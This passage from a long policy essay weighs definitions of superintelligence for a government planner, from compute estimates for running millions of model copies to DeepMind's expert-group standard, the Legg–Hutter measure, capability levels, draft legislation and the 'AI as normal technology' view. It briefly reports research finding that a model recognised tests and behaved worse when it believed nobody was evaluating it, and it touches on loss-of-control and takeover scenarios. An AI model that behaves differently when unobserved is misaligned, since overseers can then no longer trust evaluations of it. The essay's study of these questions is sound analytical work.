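| Speed of each copy | 100 tokens per second | 320,000 |

If two inputs are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 32,000 or as high as 320 million, about Karnofsky's figure. In practice some of the inputs move together, because a developer with ten times the computing power would normally train a larger model on more data. If it divided the increase evenly between model size and data, the model would be about 3.2 times larger and the number of copies would rise to only about 10 million. The basic figure of 3.2 million is also probably too high, because chips tend to generate text less efficiently than they train models, and the copies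 have to read as well as write.

On these assumptions, one training cluster could not supply both the number of copies and the speed in Amodei's definition. It could run about 3 million copies at human speed, or about 320,000 at ten times human speed. Fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed would need about 150 times as much hardware.

How much the shortfall matters depends on the risk. A terrorist needs only one good adviser, so the danger from misuse is almost the same with 300,000 copies as with 50 million. Mass unemployment would require far more copies. Three million that never rest would work about as many hours as 13 million full-time employees, an enormous workforce for one company but a small one in a world with some 5 billion working-age people. It is less clear how much the number of copies matters for a takeover. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post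 by a self-described non-specialist, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but questions whether such large numbers are critical to it. If they are not, the danger comes mainly from the copies' abilities and access, and Karnofsky's argument needs more than a large number of human-level workers.

Under the same assumptions, a rough estimate for 2026 is that 3.2 million copies running for 90 days would do about 800,000 years of work, which is within Steinhardt's range for 2030 but below his central estimate. AI has improved at mathematics faster than he expected. He cited a median forecast of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing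 over almost all their coding to AI.

Steinhardt also guessed that the 2030 model would work for several human-equivalent days before it needed correction. Amodei cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, and newer models have managed much longer tasks. METR measures how often a model finishes a task of a given length, while Steinhardt meant how long it can work unsupervised. Still, with more than three years to go, his projection looks too cautious, if anything.

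### Whether copies behave like a population

Fifty million copies of one model might not include the rivals, dissenters and whistleblowers that 50 million people would. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three engineers each overlook 10% of the flaws in a design. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. Three copies that overlook the same flaws will miss one in ten.

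Amodei concedes much of this. He points out that AI companies share training methods, which may fail in correlated ways, and that nearly all systems might derive from a few base models, so he doubts that well-behaved AIs could be relied on to keep the others in check. One possible reply is that copies can have different instructions, information and extra training. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects at most a thousand scanned brains to supply all the variety needed in the economy he describes. But a thousand different people probably vary far more than a thousand copies of one model.

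Similarity also has advantages for the copies. They can pool what they learn, as Steinhardt expects, and Hanson thinks ems copied from the same person would trust one another more than family members do. Such a country would probably be worse than 50 million people at catching its own errors but better at acting together. It would also be easier to study, because a fault in one copy is likely to be present in all of them, whereas an intelligence service can't learn what a foreign nation will do by interviewing one citizen. However, the copy may know it is being interviewed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its tests as tests, and that a model behaved worse when its beliefs were altered so that it thought nobody was evaluating it.

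Critics also object that the picture treats genius as a utility that a company could supply to its customers as it now supplies computing power. They doubt that more data and larger models will turn pattern-matching into reasoning, and they expect the result to be an imitation that fails where a person would not. AI progress on unsolved mathematics is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this objection. Planners also do not need to know whether the reasoning is genuine, since step-by-step help with a pathogen is equally dangerous either way.

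The complaint is more convincing as a point about what geniuses need. A laureate's results also depend on a laboratory, colleagues and years of failed experiments, and a data centre supplies none of these by itself. Steinhardt expected his 2030 model to be limited by the cost of experiments, its need for supervision and its uneven skills, so he preferred to call it a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human". Amodei accepts that such limits exist, and according to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he thinks about them in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence".

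### Whether the picture leaves out superintelligence

In 2026 some of Amodei's readers argued that he does not really believe in superintelligence, because he expects far less from his "country of geniuses" than a vastly smarter mind could achieve. They said such a mind might find ways around delays that look unavoidable to us, and might develop advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades. They also pointed out that human ability varies a great deal even though all human brains are about the same size and run on about 20 watts, which suggested to them that the limits of intelligence are a long way off. Other readers answered that a country of geniuses is plainly much smarter than any human, and that Amodei just expects it to have less effect than his critics do.

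The second group has the better case by Bostrom's definition. Millions of well-coordinated experts would probably count as a collective superintelligence, and running them at ten times human speed or more adds speed superintelligence. The critics are right that the picture contains little quality superintelligence. Each expert is better than a Nobel laureate, but the adviser still imagines people doing familiar jobs, and she may overlook anything that no group of people would think of.

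The omission matters more because the country might go on to build a better kind of mind, as Bostrom expected. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. So the picture probably works best for the period just after powerful AI arrives. It may go out of date quickly, which matters particularly to a planner using it to decide which defences will still work several years later.

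### What the official would decide

This picture is more useful than the argument about chess to the official drafting the government's plan, because it helps her estimate how much warning she would have. A human population takes decades to grow, but this one could start work within days of the end of training. If it worked at ten times our speed, it would do the equivalent of two and a half years' work during a 90-day public consultation. She should therefore watch for new large data centres, which take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity. That might give her a year or more of warning, provided that developers tell her what they are training. More efficient models could shorten it. If developers got the same ability from a tenth of the active parameters, the existing data centres could run ten times as many experts, and she would see no new construction.

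The picture is a reason to use her one large programme to secure the data centres. Anyone who steals the model and has enough computers gets the whole country, so a single theft could make several of the adviser's worries much worse. Amodei gives similar weight to hardware, and calls denying advanced chips to China perhaps the most important single action available. Of the ways individuals could misuse AI, he worries most about biology. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. She could address that gap by requiring suppliers by law to screen their orders, which should cost the government much less than a large programme. He ranks cyberattacks lower because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up, so protecting hospital and grid software would come later.

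She can use computing power to decide which systems need a licence, because a company can calculate it before training starts. But a threshold on training alone would be a poor guide to how many copies will run, because two models that took the same computing power to train can differ tenfold in how many copies they allow, and a developer can always rent more machines afterwards. She would want a second threshold for the capacity to run copies. Amodei advises starting with rules that make companies disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, and notes that the laws California and New York have passed exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. He also warns that Anthropic, in its own voluntary rules, repeatedly drew lines that looked important beforehand and silly in retrospect.

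Neither threshold measures ability. Three million copies of a mediocre model could use as much computing power as three million copies of a brilliant one, but only the brilliant ones would justify the licence. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to test how well a single copy performs, and on how many kinds of work.

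## The view that it should be defined as a level of performance

A regulator who tests a model needs a standard to test it against. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They use "AGI" for a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do, so matching individual experts in every field is not enough.

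### Twenty thousand experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues make this more definite by comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The superintelligence would reliably do better than the experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

With 20,000 experts, the human side puts in 200,000 expert-years of work, and the system has at most a year to produce a better result. On the rough assumptions used earlier for a single training cluster, 3.2 million copies working at human speed would put in as many years of work in about 23 days. But the system is judged on its results, and it could still lose if its copies overlook the same flaws or interfere with each other's work.

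Large groups don't help with every task. Twenty thousand novelists would not write a better novel than the best of them could alone. The definition therefore lets the human side use whatever arrangement works best, including one exceptional person.

They chose a past date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so "better than humans" is a standard that keeps rising. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their decade building a superintelligence and then have it do the task, so no system could ever be said to beat them. They think ten years would not be enough to do that with the technology of 2010. One drawback of the date is that part of a modern system's lead would come from sixteen years of better instruments and software, which today's human experts also have.

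Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent once it performs equally well with or without help from a large group of people. They rejected this "human obsolescence" standard for two reasons. It could be far harder to meet than outperforming every unaided group, because people might still add something useful long after AI had done that. The name also wrongly suggests that people would have no role left, when somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people want, even if people could no longer contribute any thinking.

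Nobody can hold the contest as described. A researcher could partly approximate it by training a system only on material from before 2010, giving it problems that large fields worked on over the following decade, and comparing its results with theirs. Later material would contain the answers, but excluding it would probably make the system weaker than the one the regulator wants to assess.

### Reasons to expect machines to pass the bar

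Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power:

- **Input and output.** A current model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** Better hardware lets a model reason faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory.** A model can keep far more in mind than a person can, and current ones have already memorised large parts of the internet.
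- **Changing hardware.** A model can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its operator can pause it, store it and restore it later.
- **Sharing experience.** Copies can exchange full records of what happened to them, and identical copies can even pool the numerical adjustments they make as they learn.

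Current models already have most of what is on the list, so an inspector could not use it to recognise a superintelligence. The list is better evidence of the direction in which AI is developing. A faster computer makes a model read and think faster, but it doesn't do this for a person.

An argument on the other side comes from Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only slowly, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions, which they then use to understand the world and each other. A machine without that limit may never need to form such abstractions. Models trained on human writing seem to have picked up many of ours, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

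The paper narrows down what a superintelligence would be like from below and from above. The approach from below extrapolates current trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The paper also projects that, even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, so that a job costing $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

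An extrapolation is a lower bound only if the trend continues, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much ability extra computing power will add. Each tenfold increase might bring the same modest improvement as the last, or ability might grow in proportion to computing power. For an upper bound, the paper uses physical and logical limits and a mathematical theory of the best possible agent. Systems far more capable than any human group could fall between these bounds, but neither bound shows how capable AI will become, or when.

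### A score for every possible agent

The theory used for the upper bound comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of the DeepMind report. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned each part of it into mathematics:

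Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times what resting on that turn would.
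- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

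Agents score higher on this measure by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well only at chess, and chess takes many bits to describe. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards would beat it by picking up simple patterns in almost any environment. A far-sighted agent that climbs a slide for a larger reward later beats one that stays at the bottom for a small reward now.

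The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with simpler ones more probable, and discards those that its observations contradict. Before each action, it weights every possible future by its probability and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when the expected benefit of what it might learn exceeds the reward it would give up by exploring.

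No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Even if the shortest programs could be found, working through all possible futures would take far too long. Hutter's review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Programmers can approximate AIXI better with more computing power, but the simplest approximations need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain.

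The score itself has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by running agents in a sample of randomly generated environments, which works for simple learning programs. A regulator would face a further complication because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with how a company trains its model rather than with the finished model that would be licensed.

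Human beings have no agreed score on Legg and Hutter's measure either. The two thought people would do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs. Until the human level is known, the measure cannot be used to tell when a machine is far above it.

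### How much depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K does too. Mathematicians settle on a language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that runs all the programs. Changing the machine normally matters little, because a translation program of fixed length can convert any program for one machine into a program for the other. But the Legg-Hutter score uses lengths as exponents, so if the translator is 100 bits long, changing the machine could raise or lower the weight of some environments by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

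Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could alter which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large without some restriction on the machine. For example, suppose an environment offers two buttons, and pressing the first leads to the maximum reward forever, while pressing the second leads to no reward ever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the first button scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the second scores below 0.001, whatever they do in the other environments.

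Leike and Hutter also constructed a "dogmatic" weighting, which puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine but punishes it forever if it deviates. An AIXI built on this weighting keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields tolerable rewards, so it never finds out that the punishment would not have come. With a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum, while an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter therefore call the score "entirely subjective".

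Much of the theory still holds. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when the task is to predict or compress a sequence, because the predictor's choices don't affect what it sees next. AIXI remains the best agent relative to whichever machine was used to define it, and it still learns to predict the consequences of what it actually does. The machines in the proofs are also contrived, but researchers still have no accepted rule for excluding such machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, accepts that a bad choice of machine can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer to the question of which machines are natural.

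*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that a claim about how well software performs is subjective unless it also covers the system that interprets and runs the software. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection is fair for a planner, because the environments she cares about, such as a ministry or a power grid, may not have short descriptions.

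Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. They need it to show that intelligence could be a continuum with no special stopping point at the human level, and it does that reasonably well once someone has chosen a reference machine. An inspector couldn't use it to determine where a particular model lies on the continuum.

### Levels, gaps and margins

Other researchers have tried to measure superintelligence directly against people. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely used set of levels based on percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system at Level 5 outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and superintelligence is general Level 5. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System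 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the scheme, lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos.

Percentiles are easy to understand, but they can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A system slightly better than the best person and one a thousand times better are both at Level 5. The comparison is also with individuals, so a system could reach the top level and still perform worse than a well-run laboratory. Google researchers followed the levels with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. That should help establish when AI reaches the human level, but not how far it exceeds it.

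The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to define how far above humans a superintelligence must be. One of its milestones is a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when the gap between the system and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group defines a superintelligent AI researcher in the same way, using the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company.

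Chess ratings are good enough to test this definition. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. If the median professional is rated 2500, the gap is 382 points, and a superintelligent player must exceed Carlsen's peak by twice that gap, which puts the threshold at 3646. Stockfish, at around 3653, just qualifies. If the median professional is rated 2450, the threshold rises to 3746 and Stockfish falls short. So even in the field where skill is measured best, whether a program that no human can beat qualifies as superintelligent depends on who counts as a typical professional.

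In other fields, the choice of scale matters more. Suppose the best scientist produces ten times as much valuable work as the median one. Measured by amount, the gap is 9 times the median's output, and a superintelligence would have to exceed the best scientist by twice that, producing 10 + 18 = 28 times the median. Measured by ratio, the gap is a factor of ten, and doubling it means outproducing the best scientist by a factor of a hundred, or 1,000 times the median. Both readings are reasonable, and a court would have no obvious basis for choosing between them.

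Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, comes closest to specifying a test that someone could run. He groups a fixed set of tasks into families, such as software or web work, and has expert teams attempt them under the same conditions and price limits as the AI. A superintelligence must beat the experts in every family by a statistical margin, for example two standard errors. It must also meet five other requirements, on matters such as how fast it improves itself, how well it coordinates with others, and its output per dollar.

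The statistical margin measures how sure we can be that the AI is better, not how much better it is. Suppose it beats the experts by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 tasks in a family, the standard error is 0.02, and the AI falls well short of the margin. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 0.005, and the same advantage is enough. The other requirements partly make up for this, but under them a system that beat every expert team and had stopped improving itself would not count as superintelligent, even though a planner would want to know about it.

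### Definitions in a petition and a bill

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition and clear enough for people deciding whether to sign. But it is unclear whether "all humans" means each person individually or everyone working together, and AI could reach the first level years before the second.

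The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a much lower bar. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Because the AI only has to match human performance, much of what researchers call AGI would be superintelligence under the bill.

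The senators used training compute, rather than this definition, to decide who has to comply. The bill's main duty, to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The evaluators would look for superintelligence, among other things.

A simple way to compare all these definitions is to ask whether an inspector could tell, before a system is built, that it would meet them.

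| Definition | Standard of comparison | Required margin | Could an inspector tell beforehand? | Could an inspector tell afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Humans | "Greatly" | No | Only in clear cases |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | A better result, about ten times faster | No | By estimate, since nobody can assemble the experts |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual human | Any | No | Where tests include the best people |
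| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best and the median professional | No | Where an agreed scale exists |
| Chojecki | Expert teams | Two standard errors, plus five other requirements | No | Yes, for the chosen tasks |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | "Significantly" | No | Only in clear cases |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, superintelligence | Human performance | None | No | Partly, since "might" escape control is a judgement |
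| Hawley and Blumenthal, duty to be evaluated | None | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |

Of these, an inspector can check only the last beforehand, and it does not measure performance. Nobody can test performance, or efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense, until a system exists. Developers can often predict a planned model's average error from the results of smaller ones, but they can't tell from that whether the model will outperform a research field. An inspector has a better chance of checking performance during training. A company that saves its model at intervals could be required to test each saved version, and to stop if one does much better than expected.

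### Uneven abilities and tests that run out

Every definition that requires superiority at virtually all tasks is hard to apply to AI because AI's abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect them to remain so, which means the first system to equal the median person at every task will already be superhuman at many. Abilities could stay uneven beyond that level. A system might surpass every human team at finding software flaws and designing proteins, yet fail most of these definitions because it manages long projects poorly.

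Chojecki deliberately penalises lopsided systems by combining his ten ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a system scores 0.95 on nine ratings and 0.05 on the tenth, with equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.86 but the geometric mean is about 0.71. A zero on any rating would reduce the whole index to zero. This is sensible for recognising general ability but unsuitable for assessing potential harm, because the lower index obscures the system's nine high ratings.

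Most tests also have a highest possible score, because someone has to write the questions and know the answers. A system that reaches that score may be slightly or vastly better than the test can measure. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that AI has been saturating many benchmarks in recent years. Combining many tests of different difficulty into a single scale solves the problem as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones. Chojecki stretches the top of his scale, so that moving from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than moving from 0.50 to 0.55, but no stretching can distinguish between two systems that both score 1.

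Chess ratings avoid the ceiling because programs can play one another. Unsolved problems also avoid it if somebody can check the solutions. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can verify. A verified proof shows, without an answer key, that a system has done something no person had done before, but it leaves open what 20,000 mathematicians would have managed with ten years to spend on the same problem. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test for what it calls "supraintelligence" that uses language models, instead of people, as its reference point. Neither approach helps much in politics or military strategy, where the only way to check a brilliant plan may be to carry it out.

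### Writing a performance level into the plan

This view would be most useful to the official drafting the government's plan in deciding which systems the rule covers, although it would not give her the single cutoff she wanted. She could require a licence above a fixed amount of training compute, as the bill does with its evaluations. Performance would then determine what the licence requires. A model that matched expert teams in a few families of tasks might need outside testing and tighter security, and one that matched them in most families might need approval before the company used it, even internally. She should set these steps at matching experts rather than far surpassing them, because a system could have been doing a research field's work for months by the time it met DeepMind's standard. AI companies similarly attach safeguards to their own capability thresholds.

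A series of levels also gives her something definite to watch for when she estimates warning time. She could decide now that the plan takes effect when independent testers find a model equal to expert teams in, say, half of the task families, which would avoid an argument later. The levels don't show how long the next one will take. If effective compute does grow tenfold a year, the step from matching experts to outperforming whole fields could be short, but that also depends on how much ability the extra compute produces, which the DeepMind paper leaves open. She would be wise to assume the step will take months and to pay for new tests before the current ones become too easy.

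To decide what to protect first, she needs separate results for each kind of task, which a single score averages away. If models are furthest ahead at finding software flaws, as some evidence suggests, hospital and grid software should move up her list. Genewein and colleagues mention another 2026 result, in which an AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's infrastructure. If costs fell fourfold each year, work like that would be 64 times cheaper within three years, for attackers as well as defenders.

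## The view that the idea misleads planners

Some researchers would tell the official to take the word "superintelligence" out of her plan. Most of them expect AI to become much more capable. They object that the word leads her to think about an imagined mind, when she would learn more from studying how organisations adopt software and what they allow it to do.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning that it will transform the economy over decades rather than years and that people can stay in control of it by ordinary means.

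They divide progress in AI into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications, such as coding assistants. People and firms adopt the applications, then slowly rearrange their work, training and laws to suit them. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with electric power gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

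Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Hospitals that had this experience will be slow to trust the next tool, however capable it is.

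Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the familiar chart that shows intelligence rising from mouse to chimpanzee to Einstein to AI. They don't think intelligence can be measured on one scale, and they think planners should care about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent. They make an exception for a few tasks like chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner can only defer to the machine.

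Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They also predict that it will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that they had never claimed the limit was biological. Their claim was about trained teams with good data, whose forecasts improve as the data and tools improve.

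That answers Alexander's point about brains, but it doesn't show how close such teams are to the limit. The prediction about persuasion is also narrower than it sounds, because it would still be true even if an AI changed a great many votes without asking anyone to act against their own interests.

### Where to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of superintelligence into two claims: greater capability gives an AI system greater power, and greater power leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on giving it safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-outs like the circuit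 breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

The market will probably punish errors that customers notice. Waymo, the self-driving company with the strongest reputation for safety, outlasted its more reckless rivals Cruise and Uber. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a case where the market did not work, because researchers still argue about which harms the platforms caused. An AI system that slowly acquired more authority than anyone intended might resemble social media more than a car crash.

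Their comparison between AI and people using AI also assumes that the AI won't act against those people. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital's staff may have an AI too, but the outcome will depend heavily on which system is better. It makes sense in such cases to ask how capable the AI is by itself.

The two men describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and acknowledge that they do not know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. This is close to Vinge's opaque wall, except that they put the wall further away and see no need to plan for what lies behind it. Their position is reasonable if the wall is decades off, which depends largely on how fast AI spreads and whether it can speed up its own development.

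### The adoption figures for 2026

So far, AI seems to be spreading through ordinary business much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites responses to a Census Bureau question showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, and on the standard form of that curve it would take a little over three years. Either would be quick compared with the electrification of factories, but a firm counts as a user long before it rebuilds anything around AI.

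Profits have changed even less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) offered two explanations for the gap. One is that AI speeds up work that was never the bottleneck. He divided a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for the result. Writing the code was only about a third of the job. If AI reduced the coding time to zero and left the rest unchanged, a project would still take two thirds as long, so the engineer would be 1.5 times as productive.

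His other explanation is reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, and then somebody has to check all its work. Most tests don't distinguish between these cases. Narayanan's team did so for models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

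These are good reasons to expect slow change in a bank or a law firm, but they are weaker evidence about AI laboratories, which write their own software, have no trouble finding staff who understand the product, and report rapid automation of their work. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarises an August 2026 piece as early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are a small sample, and the finding may soon be out of date because the field moves so fast.

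Narayanan doesn't think self-improving AI would automatically lead to superintelligence. A laboratory might announce that its model had built a successor when the model had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. Even a much better model couldn't cure cancer from inside a data centre, because clinical trials need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. The point about trials is convincing for medicine but much less so for hacking, where an attacker can test an idea on a copy of the target's software in seconds.

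Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 guide that no breakthrough in capability should by itself make readers more sceptical of their view, because the view concerns how slowly capability produces real-world effects. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A planner who accepts their view therefore still needs to watch AI laboratories for signs of recursive self-improvement.

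### Resilience or restriction

Slow adoption gives no protection against people who want to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson made this his main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asked whether AI is normal. He accepted their account of jobs but not of risk, and thought the dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how governments prepare.

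Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. For biological weapons, this means screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it means paying people to find flaws and giving hospitals, schools and small public agencies the tools that technology companies already have. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think these restrictions delay access by a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions also leave a country dependent on a single barrier, and the damage is worse if that barrier fails and nobody has prepared.

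The best precedent for this view is automated software for finding security flaws, which has outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download it, but defenders ended up benefiting most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Before that, 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A planner might accept a rough transition like that with a new hacking tool but not with a tool that helps people make pathogens, because protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software.

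Some measures that help in one future do harm in the other, which makes the choice harder. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing powerful models openly would strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They still recommend it, cautiously, while asking governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a government may not be able to change course on open release.

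*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, including the reply's own writer, would like it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

### Whether general intelligence is the wrong target

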